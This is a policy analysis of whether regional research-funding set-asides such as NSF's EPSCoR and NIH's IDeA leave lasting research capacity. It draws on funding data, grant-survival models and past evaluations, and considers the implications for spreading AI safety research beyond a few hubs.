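# Do Funding Set-Asides for Underfunded Regions Build Lasting Research Capacity? The Evidence and What It Predicts for AI Safety

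## What are regional set-asides, and what would count as lasting capacity?

A regional set-aside is a share of a public research budget that only certain places may compete for, usually those that win little in open competition. The longest-running example is the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began in 1978 for a handful of states and now runs for 25 states and three territories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a similar programme for biomedical research, and the European Union runs comparable schemes for member countries with weaker research systems. The rationale is that some years of reserved money can give a place the people, equipment and experience to compete without further help.

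Some governments and funders now hope for the same in artificial intelligence. AI safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended, measuring their dangerous abilities, and preventing severe harm from them. Much of it happens in a few places, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and some of it needs more computing power ("compute") than most universities can afford. People who want to spread the work argue that able researchers live elsewhere too, and that a field with so few employers and cities is narrower than it should be. Public money has gone to compute first. With its State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, NSF aims to widen access for researchers, students and educators through regional partnerships. Those hubs serve AI-enabled science in general, so any lesson from them for safety research is an inference. Lessons from EPSCoR are inferences too, but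 EPSCoR has more than 45 years of history and the AI schemes have almost none.

### How US research grants work, and why the money concentrates

Much of the federal money for university research goes out project by project. A researcher writes a proposal, an NSF programme officer sends it to outside experts, a panel often discusses it, and the officer recommends an award or a refusal. NSF calls this merit review. Until December 2025 its rules called for at least three reviews per proposal. Then, when NSF had fewer staff and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, its staff memorandum *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) cut the minimum to two, let an NSF employee write one of those if the search for outside reviewers fails, and allowed officers to recommend an award without panel discussion. The new rules took effect on 15 December, according to *National Science Board Releases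 Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, a US association of social science organisations. They may change again. NSF has dropped, for now, a plan to align its grantmaking with a proposal from the White House budget office, as van Deelen (2026) reported in November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*.

The funding rate, the usual measure of how hard the competition is, is the number of new competitive awards in a fiscal year (FY, ending 30 September in the US) divided by the number of competitive proposals NSF acted on that year. NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) puts the rate at 28 percent in FY 2020 and 26 percent in FY 2021. In FY 2025 NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and funded 8,377, or about 19 percent. Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) reports that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September 2026,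 against 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The success rate for NIH research project grants also fell in FY 2025, as applications rose and NIH made fewer new awards at a higher average cost (NIH, 2026). A group that comes off reserved money now faces much harder competition than one that did so in 2021, and this alone could make a set-aside look less effective than it used to.

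Merit review has no rule favouring any region, but research funding is concentrated in a few states. Five states (California, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Colorado) received 37 percent of NSF's research funds between FY 2013 and FY 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR)* (2017). The 27 jurisdictions then in EPSCoR had roughly a fifth of the US population but received about 10 percent. Part of the reason is that a university with good laboratories, experienced researchers and a capable grants office can write more convincing proposals, and each grant it wins pays for more of these advantages. Leading states also kept investing. The National Academies' *The Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research* (2013) reports that the ten states with the most research funding in 1977 still headed the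 list more than thirty years later. Some of the concentration reflects population, though. In the report's ranking of states by federal research funding per person, several EPSCoR states were in the top ten.

Congress had worried about this from the start. The National Science Foundation Act of 1950 requires NSF to strengthen basic research throughout the country and "avoid undue concentration of such research and education". The Act does not define "undue", and in 2014 evaluators commissioned by NSF were still recommending that the agency define it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

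### EPSCoR

In the late 1970s several members of Congress complained that a few states got too much of NSF's money. NSF's governing board responded in 1978 with a resolution creating EPSCoR, and Congress directed about $1 million to it for FY 1979. Seven states received planning grants in 1980. Five of them (Arkansas, Maine, Montana, South Carolina and West Virginia) then won five years of funding, most of it for individual researchers. Richard Atkinson, NSF's director while the agency was planning the programme, wrote that "no support would be provided beyond five years", because by then scientists in those states should be able to compete for ordinary grants.

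All five were still in the programme in FY 2025. The National Academies committee called the original goal "politically astute but unrealistic", because a few million dollars over five years could hardly match what other states had built over decades. Congress accepted the programme's permanence in 2017 by changing the first word of its name from "Experimental" to "Established".

Historically, a state or territory qualified for EPSCoR if it received no more than 0.75 percent of NSF's funding over the most recent five years, leaving out EPSCoR's own infrastructure awards and NSF money that went to other federal agencies. (The window was three years when the Congressional Research Service described the rule.) A jurisdiction between 0.75 and 0.80 percent could stay for up to five more years. Because the rule ignores population, some members would find it very hard to leave. Sixteen states have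 less than 0.75 percent of the US population, and several have less than 0.25 percent, so those several would have to win more than three times their population share of funding to leave. Iowa had lost its eligibility by 2016 but is now a member again. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 froze the membership through FY 2027, so Alabama has stayed in even though it received 0.96 percent of NSF's funding over FY 2021 to FY 2025, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

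NSF spent $251.18 million on EPSCoR in FY 2025 through three instruments. Infrastructure awards, which fund people as well as equipment, accounted for $217.26 million of it, spread over 125 new awards. One type, E-CORE, pays up to $8 million over four years for networks and facilities that serve a whole state, and NSF can renew it once for the same amount. Another, E-RISE, pays up to $7 million over four years for a research team in a field the state has named as a priority, with a possible renewal of up to $4.5 million over three years. Other awards fund teams that span several EPSCoR jurisdictions, and fellowships send early-career faculty on long visits to leading laboratories.

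Co-funding is much smaller, at $33.38 million for 120 awards. A researcher in an EPSCoR state applies to an ordinary NSF programme and competes with all other applicants. If reviewers judge the proposal good enough and the programme recommends it but cannot afford it alone, EPSCoR may pay part of the cost. In FY 2025 EPSCoR put $16.22 million into 52 CAREER awards, NSF's grants for promising early-career faculty. The last instrument, outreach, cost $530,000 and covers workshops and visits by NSF staff to tell researchers in these states what NSF funds and whom to ask.

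NIH's equivalent is the Institutional Development Award (IDeA), which Congress ordered in 1993. In FY 2015 it was larger than EPSCoR, at $273.3 million against $165.5 million. It pays for statewide networks that give students access to biomedical research, and for Centers of Biomedical Research Excellence (COBRE), in which junior faculty run related projects under senior mentors. A COBRE can receive funding for up to 15 years, in three five-year phases, and must submit a new application for each. That is three times as long as Atkinson had in mind for EPSCoR. But unlike EPSCoR as a whole, COBRE funding has a fixed end, so these centres are unusually useful for studying what remains after the money stops.

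### Two things that both go by the name "set-aside"

EPSCoR's own budget is a set-aside in the strict sense because universities in California or Massachusetts cannot compete for its infrastructure awards. Since 2022, people have also used the word for a target that covers NSF's research and education funding as a whole. The CHIPS and Science Act provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires NSF to award a minimum share of that funding to institutions in EPSCoR jurisdictions. The share was 15.5 percent in FY 2023, rises to 17 percent in FY 2026 and 18 percent in FY 2027, and reaches 20 percent in FY 2029. NSF has to meet these percentages only "to the maximum extent practicable" and in a manner consistent with merit review. The total used to calculate the share excludes polar research and the running costs of large facilities, and NSF may count a consortium's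 entire award toward the share if the lead institution is in an EPSCoR jurisdiction.

NSF reported that EPSCoR jurisdictions received $1,373.14 million in FY 2025, or 20.5 percent of the relevant funding. That was above the year's target of 16.5 percent and already above the FY 2029 target. Less than a fifth of the money came from the EPSCoR budget, and the rest came through NSF's other programmes. A finding about EPSCoR awards therefore applies to only a small part of what the target counts, and a state can help NSF meet the target without holding a reserved award. A percentage target also doesn't protect jurisdictions from cuts to NSF's total budget. For FY 2027 the administration has requested $3.96 billion in discretionary funds for NSF, down from the $8.75 billion that Congress enacted for FY 2026. Whether the target takes money from stronger applicants elsewhere is politically disputed.

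### Three tests of lasting capacity

Research capacity is the people, equipment, support staff and institutional arrangements that let a place do research. Funding nearly always produces some capacity while it lasts. In FY 2025, EPSCoR's infrastructure projects supported 2,244 faculty and 1,825 graduate students and reported 1,698 publications, but only 45 new faculty hires. The hires are more likely to stay, provided the university takes over their salaries. Capacity is lasting if it persists after the reserved money ends, and three tests help determine whether it will.

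First, the group should still exist some years after the award ends, with most of its people and a comparable output. A centre that closes within a year of its last payment fails this test, however much it published before then. If the award is renewed, or the group moves to another reserved programme, the test applies only after that funding ends.

A group can pass that test on a university subsidy or a state appropriation, so it also matters whether it wins money in open competition, from funders who reserve nothing for its region. Universities in EPSCoR jurisdictions had a funding rate of 24 percent in FY 2025, against 20 percent for all universities, but the count probably includes EPSCoR's own awards. Without the 125 infrastructure awards and the 120 co-funded ones, about 1,156 awards remain from 5,920 proposals, or 19.5 percent. The true figure for ordinary competition would be slightly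 higher, because the 5,920 presumably still include proposals for infrastructure awards. It seems safest not to count co-funded grants as open wins, since reviewers approved them but they would have gone unfunded without EPSCoR. The $588.10 million in other grants that infrastructure projects reported for FY 2025 is also weak evidence, because the projects supplied the figures themselves while their EPSCoR awards were still running.

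The last test is whether the group survives its founder's departure. Many research groups in less well-funded places form around one energetic scientist, whose success makes a better offer from elsewhere more likely. If the staff and grants leave with that person, the award has advanced one person's career, but the region has lost most of what it paid for. A group passes if the university appoints a successor and the work continues. This test takes the longest of the three to observe.

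### What would have happened anyway

A group may pass all three tests for reasons that have little to do with the set-aside. Measuring the programme's effect requires comparing the group with its counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same group or place without the programme. Nobody can observe that directly, and simple before-and-after comparisons are a poor substitute because reviewers choose the groups they think most promising, some of which would have grown anyway. A 2009 study described by the Congressional Research Service found that scientists in EPSCoR projects had larger collaborative networks than non-participating colleagues in the same states. The projects could have expanded those networks, or well-connected scientists could have been more likely to get into the projects.

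A state enters EPSCoR because its share of NSF funding has been low. In a small state, one large grant can change that share considerably, so after a poor run it will tend to recover with or without help. The programme may also displace other money. Another 2009 study concluded that in some states, success in winning federal research funds may have led the state government to contribute less to its universities.

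A convincing evaluation would compare winners with similar non-winners, such as applicants who narrowly missed an award or states just above the eligibility line. Congress asked the National Academies committee to assess how effective EPSCoR was. The committee said in 2013 that it could not do this rigorously with the data and time it had, and found that nobody else had done a rigorous quantitative assessment. NSF must send Congress another report by 31 December 2026 on the gains in research capacity in EPSCoR jurisdictions since August 2022, but the U.S. Code does not require a comparison group.

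## How could temporary money leave a permanent group, and where does the chain break?

Supporters of set-asides expect a temporary award to create a permanent research group in the following way. The award pays a university to hire researchers and buy equipment. The researchers produce results, including the preliminary data that make a proposal convincing, and use these to win grants in open competition. The university then takes over their salaries, partly because outside grants also bring it money for overheads. Students stay in the region after their training, or the group's reputation attracts others. By the time the award ends, the group can do without it.

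A programme can look healthy at each stage and still leave few groups behind, because each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about a third of the time. The steps are probably not independent, since a well-run university will tend to manage several of them well.

### Where each step can fail

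EPSCoR awards often pay for things other than new posts. Meek and Nisar (2020), in *Study of the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR)*, a report by the contractor 2M Research, coded the activities in 61 recent award reports from all 31 current and former EPSCoR jurisdictions. The reports most often mentioned computing and data infrastructure, followed by workshops and undergraduate research experience. The ten least-mentioned activities included hiring faculty, postdoctoral fellows, other research staff and administrators. The counts are rough because some reports were only brief lists or covered just a project's closing extension, but they fit the small number of faculty hires that EPSCoR's infrastructure projects reported for FY 2025.

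A microscope or computing cluster needs someone to run and repair it, and a university may find a technician's salary easier to cut than a professor's. If the award paid the technician and nobody else will, the machine may soon go unused. An observer can check who pays for the technician and the service contract after the award ends, and how many hours a year people use the machine.

Even if the university does hire, new researchers need time to produce results, and heavy teaching slows them down. Meek and Nisar advise evaluators to record teaching loads, and the rules for buying researchers out of teaching, in the first year of every award. The hires who produce good results may leave for richer universities. Average staff turnover would hide this, so it is better to check whether the two or three most successful hires are still there three years later, and whether those who left took their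 grants with them.

Winning open grants depends on that earlier work because, as *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* explains, reviewers have to treat past achievements as evidence of an applicant's ability. A group can get stuck here if it becomes good at winning reserved money and rarely tries for anything else. An early sign would be few proposals to ordinary programmes midway through the award, well before anyone could count wins. Some universities may not know how many proposals their staff submit, and Meek and Nisar suggest checking that too.

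A university can easily promise at the start of an award to take over salaries, but keeping that promise is expensive when the award ends. The clearest evidence that it will do so is a permanent post in its own budget before the reserved money runs out; a series of one-year extensions is a bad sign. The state government can also undo this step by cutting its own support once federal money arrives. Economists call this crowding out, and it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary budget cut. Meek and Nisar's checklist includes how state support for education and research changed over the five years before a project, which at least gives a starting point. An observer would then compare the state's later spending with that trend and with spending in similar states.

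Students are the least reliable part of the sequence. Meek and Nisar report that more than half of US citizens who earn a doctorate in one state later work in another. They suspect that Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota, which train many graduate students for their size, lose a lot of them because they have too few suitable jobs. Students who leave may do good science elsewhere, so the money isn't wasted nationally, but the region has paid to train another region's workforce. Whether a group's graduates are still in the state five years later is a better measure than the number of degrees.

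### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

The hopeful case rests largely on cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the way success in science breeds more success. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* recounts that productive scientists get more recognition, which helps them produce more, and that of two equally good papers, the one by the better-known author gets more attention. The effect seems to apply to money as well. In one competition, applicants just above the funding line went on to collect more than twice as much funding as those just below it. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, this was partly because winners had more resources for applying and partly because losers stopped competing. If a reserved award can stand in for that first win and keep people applying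 who would otherwise have given up, a few years of money could have effects for decades.

There are reasons to discount this. In a British study of early-career medical awards, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winners later brought in more research income but did no better on other academic measures across the whole sample, although women who won gained in citations and influence. So a first award may help a group get money without making its research much better. *Early-career setback and future career impact* raises the possibility that early rejection screens out less determined researchers and spurs the rest to try harder, in which case sparing a group from open competition would deprive it of these benefits. It is also unclear whether reviewers give a reserved award as much weight as one won in open competition.

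Established groups elsewhere also benefit from cumulative advantage, so a newcomer has to gain on them while they keep growing. *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”* cites studies of Germany's Excellence Initiative, a national competition for extra university funding. In those studies, most of the winning universities already held leading or average positions, and very few universities moved up or down the rankings afterwards. The scheme did not reserve money for weak regions, so it can't show what a set-aside would have done.

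A second theory concerns size. People often say that a research group needs a critical mass, and Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure it. They used the grades that UK universities received in a national research assessment in 2008. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who could work together, so if those contacts matter, average quality should rise with size. Past some size, which they call N_c, nobody can keep up with all their colleagues. The group splits into smaller circles, and quality rises slowly or levels off. Kenna and Berche fitted two straight lines that meet at N_c:

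quality = a₁ + b₁N below N_c, and a₂ + b₂N above it.

A group's total strength is its quality times N, so adding one person raises it by about a₁ + 2b₁N in a smaller group and a₂ + 2b₂N in a larger one. These gains are equal when N = (a₂ − a₁)/[2(b₁ − b₂)], which is half of N_c. This size is the critical mass. Below it, a discipline gains more by giving a new post to a large group, because a newcomer to the small one would have too few people to work with.

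The estimated critical mass is about 6 people in applied mathematics, 10 in biology, 13 in physics and 2 or fewer in pure mathematics. Computer science has three estimates, 6, 16 and 25, which fit the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche take this to mean that computer science is several disciplines with different ways of working. The range is too wide to be much use in planning a new computer science group.

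Kenna and Berche describe groups below critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but they did not follow small groups over time to see which ones closed. Their threshold marks the size at which an extra researcher adds most, rather than the size a group needs to survive. Good groups may also attract more people, which would explain some of the link between size and quality. Kenna and Berche accept this but consider it secondary, because on its own it would not make quality level off at a certain size. A later paper on the same model, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that some small groups do as well as large ones or better.

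With those cautions, the model's implications for set-asides are mixed. Moving staff from a large group to a medium-sized one raises the total strength of a discipline, which favours spreading research out. Scattering single posts among very small groups raises it much less. New Mexico EPSCoR's *NM Science And Technology Plan 2026* (2026) describes the programme's newer awards as a shift from a single topic-focused centre towards strengthening the whole research system. That shift may well produce better grants offices and shared facilities, but it could leave no single group large enough to last.

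The third theory is about nearby researchers outside the group. Economists think that people in specialised work are more productive near others in the same field, because ideas and job offers spread easily among them. Meek and Nisar mention such informal networks of researchers as one benefit of having many science graduates in a state. This puts a group far from any hub at a disadvantage. An employer in the hub can afford to pay a researcher more because the researcher will get more done there, and the remote university has fewer candidates when it needs a replacement. An award can match the salary for a few years, but it can't provide a local community of researchers in the same field. The disadvantage is probably smaller where the research is partly about the place itself, as in an EPSCoR collaboration between Alaska and Hawaii on climate change and Pacific water resources.

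### How many proposals it takes to survive

Even a group that manages everything else well must keep winning grants, and how hard that is depends on the competition. Suppose, for illustration, that a group needs two live grants to pay its people and each grant lasts four years. It must then win one every two years. In FY 2024 NSF evaluated about 40,000 proposals and made about 11,000 awards, a funding rate of roughly 27 percent. At that rate the group would have to write about 1.9 proposals a year, and at 10 percent it would have to write 5.

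Most small groups can't simply write more proposals, so suppose this one submits two a year regardless of the funding rate. Over four years it submits eight, and at a funding rate of p the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸. The chance that it has the two active grants it needs is the chance that at least two of its last eight proposals succeeded.

| Funding rate | Proposals a year needed to average two live grants | Chance of no win in four years, at two proposals a year | Chance of having two or more live grants, at two proposals a year |
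|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.9 | 8% | 68% |
| 19% | 2.6 | 19% | 47% |
| 15% | 3.3 | 27% | 34% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 43% | 19% |
| 8% | 6.3 | 51% | 13% |

Even at 27 percent, the group is short of money about a third of the time. It therefore needs a university that will cover salaries between grants, so winning grants and having the university take over salaries depend on each other. At 10 percent, the same group will probably fail.

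Some of the model's assumptions are too favorable. Research grants averaged 3.0 years in FY 2025, not the four the model assumes, and NSF funded 18 percent of proposals for them, according to its latest budget request. On those figures the group needs about 3.7 proposals a year. The model also gives every group the average chance, and newcomers in weak regions probably have less. Variation between groups also makes long periods without an award more common. If half of all groups had a 29 percent chance per proposal and half had 9 percent, the average would still be 19 percent, but 27 percent of groups would win nothing in four years, up from 19 percent.

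The calculation overstates the risk of failure in other ways, since groups learn from rejections and can apply to other funders. They can also pool their risk. Three investigators who each send two proposals a year have 24 attempts in four years. At a 10 percent funding rate, the chance that all of them fail is 8 percent, the same as for a lone investigator with a 27 percent funding rate. This is perhaps a better argument for critical mass than research quality, though three people also need more than two grants and have to be willing to share.

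NSF's funding rate fell between FY 2024 and FY 2025 because awards dropped by about a quarter while proposals rose by nearly a tenth. Quinn counted 6,200 awards by mid-September 2026, which would mean a rate of about 14 percent if NSF handled as many proposals as the year before. The administration's FY 2027 request implies a rate of 8 percent overall and 7 percent for research grants. At 7 percent, with grants that average 3.2 years, the model group would need to submit about nine proposals a year. The rate may not fall that far, because Congress gave NSF more than twice what the administration requested for FY 2026.

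A stable agency budget might not protect the group either. Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) reports that NSF spent its full appropriation in FY 2025, yet the budgets of new awards fell by more than a quarter, to about $6 billion. One cause is a change in how agencies pay. Wen (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, says that NSF has largely stopped paying grants in yearly instalments and now pays them in full at the start. NIH is moving the same way, and Berg (2026) discusses the effect on applicants' chances in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*.

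Suppose an agency with a fixed budget supports 100 four-year grants at a time and starts 25 new ones a year. If it switches from yearly instalments to paying for each new grant in full at the start, instalments on the old grants still take three-quarters of the first year's budget, and the rest pays for only about six new grants. New starts don't return to 25 until the fourth year. A group whose reserved award ends during the first three years is much more likely to close than an otherwise identical group whose award ended just before the switch.

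The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the number of NIH awards fell again in FY 2026. Universities use past funding patterns to plan their support for researchers between grants, and those patterns have become a poor guide. That support is becoming less certain just as gaps between grants become more common. Whether a group lasts therefore depends on how much funding is available in open competition as well as on the set-aside.

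### NSF's attempt to model the chain

NSF hired 2M Research to put the whole sequence into a testable form, which led to Meek and Nisar's study, dated May 2020 and published in June 2022. Their framework, Academic Research Excellence and Competitiveness, replaces the usual measure of competitiveness, a state's share of grant money, with five elements: acquiring resources, producing knowledge, attracting people, building a reputation and contributing to the economy. Each element can apply to an individual, a project team, a university or a whole state. Meek and Nisar arranged the elements in order, from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes, and expected teams to change faster than universities and universities faster than states.

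They used public data to test parts of this with structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions at once. States whose universities did more research produced more science and engineering doctorates per resident. Those states also had more doctorate holders in the workforce, and states with a larger share of doctorate holders tended to have higher NSF funding rates. Producing more doctorates was not directly linked to a higher funding rate. This surprised the researchers, but it makes sense if so many graduates leave. The funding rate seems to depend on how many doctorate holders a state keeps or attracts.

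This is suggestive at best. The state-level model covered only 55 jurisdictions and fitted the data poorly. It also left out the activities the awards paid for, because data on them existed only for EPSCoR jurisdictions. A separate analysis that grouped states by their circumstances put Alabama, Kentucky and Louisiana with Massachusetts and Washington, largely, it seems, because of population. Meek and Nisar write that their study "is not an evaluation" and that its data cannot support causal conclusions about how to raise competitiveness.

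State totals may also be the wrong place to look, since most of the steps happen to individual people. In *Evaluating the Improved Research Capacity of EPSCoR States*, Melkers and Wu (2009) argued for studying scientists and their networks instead. Meek and Nisar recommend small studies of states on either side of the eligibility line, though they expect only exploratory evidence from these. NSF's *Academic Research Excellence & Competitiveness Study* (2023), a short summary of what the agency calls a pilot study, concludes that an effect on a state's competitiveness takes 20 years or longer to see. An E-CORE award lasts eight years if NSF renews it.

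## Has EPSCoR made its states more competitive?

NSF's pilot study estimated that EPSCoR would take 20 years or more to have an effect on a state, and the first five states have now been in the program for 45. States that joined before 2000 win a larger share of NSF's money than they did at the start, while the average share of later entrants has hardly changed. It is much less clear how much of the early states' gain came from EPSCoR, with published estimates of its contribution ranging from about 4 percent to about 40 percent of their NSF funding.

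### What NSF reports

Each year NSF sends Congress a table that groups EPSCoR's members into cohorts by year of entry and compares each member's average share of NSF funding in its first five years with its share in the latest five. The table below adds a middle period, calculated by averaging the state figures in *Better Reporting Could Give More Visibility into Gains in States’ Research Competitiveness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

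| Year of entry | Current members | Average share, first five years | Average share, FY 2017–21 | Average share, FY 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5 | 0.19% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| 1985 | 8 | 0.19% | 0.32% | 0.40% |
| 1987 | 4 | 0.17% | 0.30% | 0.43% |
| 1992 | 2 | 0.28% | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| 2000 or later | 9 | 0.44% | 0.47% | 0.47% |

Results varied widely between states. Idaho rose from 0.08 to 0.41 percent and Alabama from 0.33 to 0.96, while Maine stayed at 0.27 and Wyoming fell from 0.20 to 0.18. The amount of EPSCoR money does not explain the difference between Maine and Alabama, at least in recent years. According to GAO, Maine received $68.7 million from the programme between FY 2012 and FY 2021, and Alabama received $68.3 million. Alabama has more than three times as many people, which gives it more universities and researchers who can turn the money into proposals. Wyoming's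 result looks better given that the state has under 0.2 percent of the US population.

At this pace, few of the early states will leave EPSCoR soon. The 1980 entrants' share took 45 years to grow from 0.19 to 0.40 percent, and the threshold for leaving is 0.75 percent. They will reach it in roughly 38 more years if their share keeps growing by the same proportion each year (about 1.7 percent), or in about 75 years if it grows by the same number of percentage points each year.

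NSF has also raised the funding limit below which states can join EPSCoR. *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research* (Zuckerman, Parker and colleagues, 2014), a review of the programme's whole history that NSF commissioned from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, shows that the limit in 1980 was $1 million of NSF funding, or about 0.1 percent of the total. It was about 0.2 percent in the mid-1980s and 0.5 percent in 1992. By FY 2013, all five of the 1980 entrants and nine of the 12 that joined in 1985 and 1987 were above the limit under which they had joined. This is less impressive than it sounds, since NSF's table already puts Maine at 0.27 percent and South Carolina at 0.41 percent in their first five years, both above the 1980 limit. Still, some states remain in EPSCoR partly because NSF raised the limit faster than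 their shares of funding grew.

### Why the table cannot show that EPSCoR caused the gains

NSF's table has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether states outside the programme did as well. EPSCoR also chose its members because they were doing badly, so some would probably have recovered without it.

NSF also applies different eligibility rules to the two periods in the table. It uses the rule in force when each state entered for the first five years, and the current rule for the latest five. Zuckerman and colleagues record that the 1980 and 1985 rules counted all NSF funding, the 1992 rule counted only money for universities, and the rules after 2000 counted only NSF's main research account. In 2019, NSF added funding for education and large equipment to the count.

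GAO used a single definition throughout, NSF's science and engineering funding for universities and nonprofit institutions, and its data show a much smaller gain than NSF's table. In 2020 dollars, states that joined before 2000 averaged $9.1 million in FY 1979 and $28.0 million in FY 2019, about 3.1 times as much. States that never joined went from an average of $86.4 million to $233.5 million, or 2.7 times as much. The 18 early entrants in GAO's data received about 7.0 percent of the money in 1979 and 7.9 percent in 2019. Their share therefore grew by about an eighth, whereas NSF's table shows a doubling. Single years are noisy, so neither figure is exact.

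The National Science Foundation (NSF) also corrected its own baselines. Its *EPSCoR Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* reported a 17 percent gain for the cohort that joined from 2000 onwards. A year later, NSF put the gain at 8 percent. Most of the drop comes from the starting average, which went from 0.41 percent to the correct 0.44 percent, although the starting figures for the individual states had not changed.

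The table rightly excludes EPSCoR's infrastructure awards from each state's share, but it includes co-funded awards. EPSCoR paid $33.38 million towards co-funded awards in FY 2025 and usually covers no more than half of their cost, so they were worth at least about $67 million. That is roughly three-quarters of a percent of NSF's budget, compared with a combined share of about 12.2 percent for all 28 members.

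NSF drops Missouri, Tennessee and Utah from the table because they grew past the limit and lost their eligibility. This makes the programme look less successful, since the later cohort's average excludes the three members that ended up with the largest shares. It is unclear whether EPSCoR contributed much to their success, as none of them was in it for long.

The timing of the gains is a final reason to doubt that they reflect greater competitiveness. The 1980 cohort took nearly four decades to gain its first 0.15 percentage points, then gained another 0.06 in the four years between the last two columns above. The 1987 cohort made half of its total gain in those four years. Congress's target for the share of NSF money that goes to EPSCoR jurisdictions took effect in FY 2023, so it covers three of the last five years in the table. A legal instruction to spend more in these states would raise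 their share whether or not their researchers had become more competitive. But the target can't fully explain the gains, because it applied equally to the later entrants, and their average didn't change.

### Did the share of the money really change?

Outside evaluators have disagreed even about the basic trend, mostly because they measured different things. *Report on the Evaluation of NSF's EPSCoR Program*, an early and favourable evaluation that the consultancy COSMOS produced for NSF in 1999, found that the average EPSCoR state's share of all federal money for academic research rose from 0.25 percent in 1980 to 0.40 percent in 1994. Its share of NSF money rose from 0.26 to 0.34 percent over the same period.

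The evaluators ruled out population growth as the cause of the rise, because the EPSCoR states grew by 9 percent over the period and the others by 18 percent. They also ruled out a handful of successful states as the cause, because 10 of the 19 members beat the national average. But 10 is only just over half, and the evaluation did not compare EPSCoR members with similar states outside the programme. Membership also grew from five to 19 between the two dates. If the 1980 figure covers only the five founders, as the wording suggests, the arrival of larger states would have raised the average by itself. That can't explain the whole rise, because every cohort gained.

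The same evaluation has evidence on whether EPSCoR simply picked researchers who would have succeeded anyway. EPSCoR then aimed to fund proposals that reviewers rated good or very good and to send excellent ones to NSF's ordinary programmes. In a sample of 48 proposals from 1991 and 1992, reviewers' comments showed that four were scientifically excellent, and EPSCoR had turned down all four. So the programme's early results, whatever their size, did not come from backing the very strongest applicants in each state.

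Fourteen years later, the National Academies committee was more pessimistic. States eligible for EPSCoR received about the same share of federal academic science and engineering funds in 2009 as in 1979. The committee thought that research capacity in these states had grown, but in most cases not by enough to change their standing, because universities elsewhere had grown too. Its figure covers a fixed group of states, so changes in membership don't affect it. But many of those states had joined only in the previous decade, and they had about half of the group's NSF money to begin with, so any gain among the older members would be hard to see in the total.

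Zuckerman and colleagues, who looked only at NSF, found the opposite a year later. By their count, the share of NSF's university research and development funding that went to the 31 jurisdictions then in the programme rose from about 10 percent in 1980 to more than 15 percent. GAO's figures, which cover 28 of those 31, rise from 14.6 percent in 1979 to 16.0 percent in 2019. The two sets of figures differ mainly at the start, most likely because GAO's wider category includes education and other non-research spending, which NSF may have spread more evenly in the 1970s. If so, the EPSCoR states' share of NSF research money grew considerably, while their share of all NSF money grew only a little.

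### How much of the gain did EPSCoR cause?

Three studies have tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme. The first, *Tackling Undue Concentration of Federal Research Funding* (*Research Policy*, 2010), by public administration professor Yonghong Wu, found a significant but quite small increase in a state's share of federal research funding after it became eligible, according to GAO. In a passage quoted by the National Academies committee, Wu explains that states with stronger universities capture most of each increase in federal research spending, so EPSCoR states can receive more money without increasing their share. Wu thinks the distribution "would have been even more uneven" without the programme.

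Zuckerman and colleagues modelled the yearly growth of each state's NSF funding from 1980 to 2009. They excluded EPSCoR's infrastructure awards and controlled for recessions, other federal research money, and changes in the number and size of ordinary NSF awards. Underlying growth was about 3 percent a year in states outside EPSCoR and states that joined in 2000 or later. It was about 6 percent in states that joined in 1980, 1985 or 1987, and about 4.5 percent in those that joined in 1992.

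They then reran the model without the EPSCoR terms and with every state growing at 3 percent. In this simulation, the average state that joined in 1980 or 1987 has about 0.3 percent of NSF funding instead of 0.5 percent, or about 40 percent less. The share is about a quarter lower for states that joined in 1985, 5 percent lower for those that joined in 1992 and 1 percent lower for later entrants.

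The main weakness is that the simulation assumes EPSCoR caused the whole difference in growth rates, as the evaluators acknowledge. A state that starts with very little funding can grow quickly in percentage terms with only a few extra grants, and its university system may have been expanding for reasons unrelated to EPSCoR. The model also suggested that the effect wears off, with the early cohorts returning to the ordinary growth rate 25 to 30 years after joining, but that result was only weakly significant.

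As a check, the team added up NSF awards to faculty whom EPSCoR had helped to hire, to researchers whose first NSF award it had co-funded, and to centres and facilities that the researchers in charge credited to EPSCoR. These awards made up 20 to 40 percent of NSF funding to the pre-2000 cohorts since 2000, and less than 10 percent for the later cohorts. Attributing all of this money to EPSCoR assumes that the universities would not otherwise have hired those people and that the co-funded researchers would never have won a first award. Neither can be true in every case, so the figures are best read as upper limits. The count also relies heavily on the judgement of grantees, who credited EPSCoR, at least in part, with 10 of the 11 large NSF research centres in the early states.

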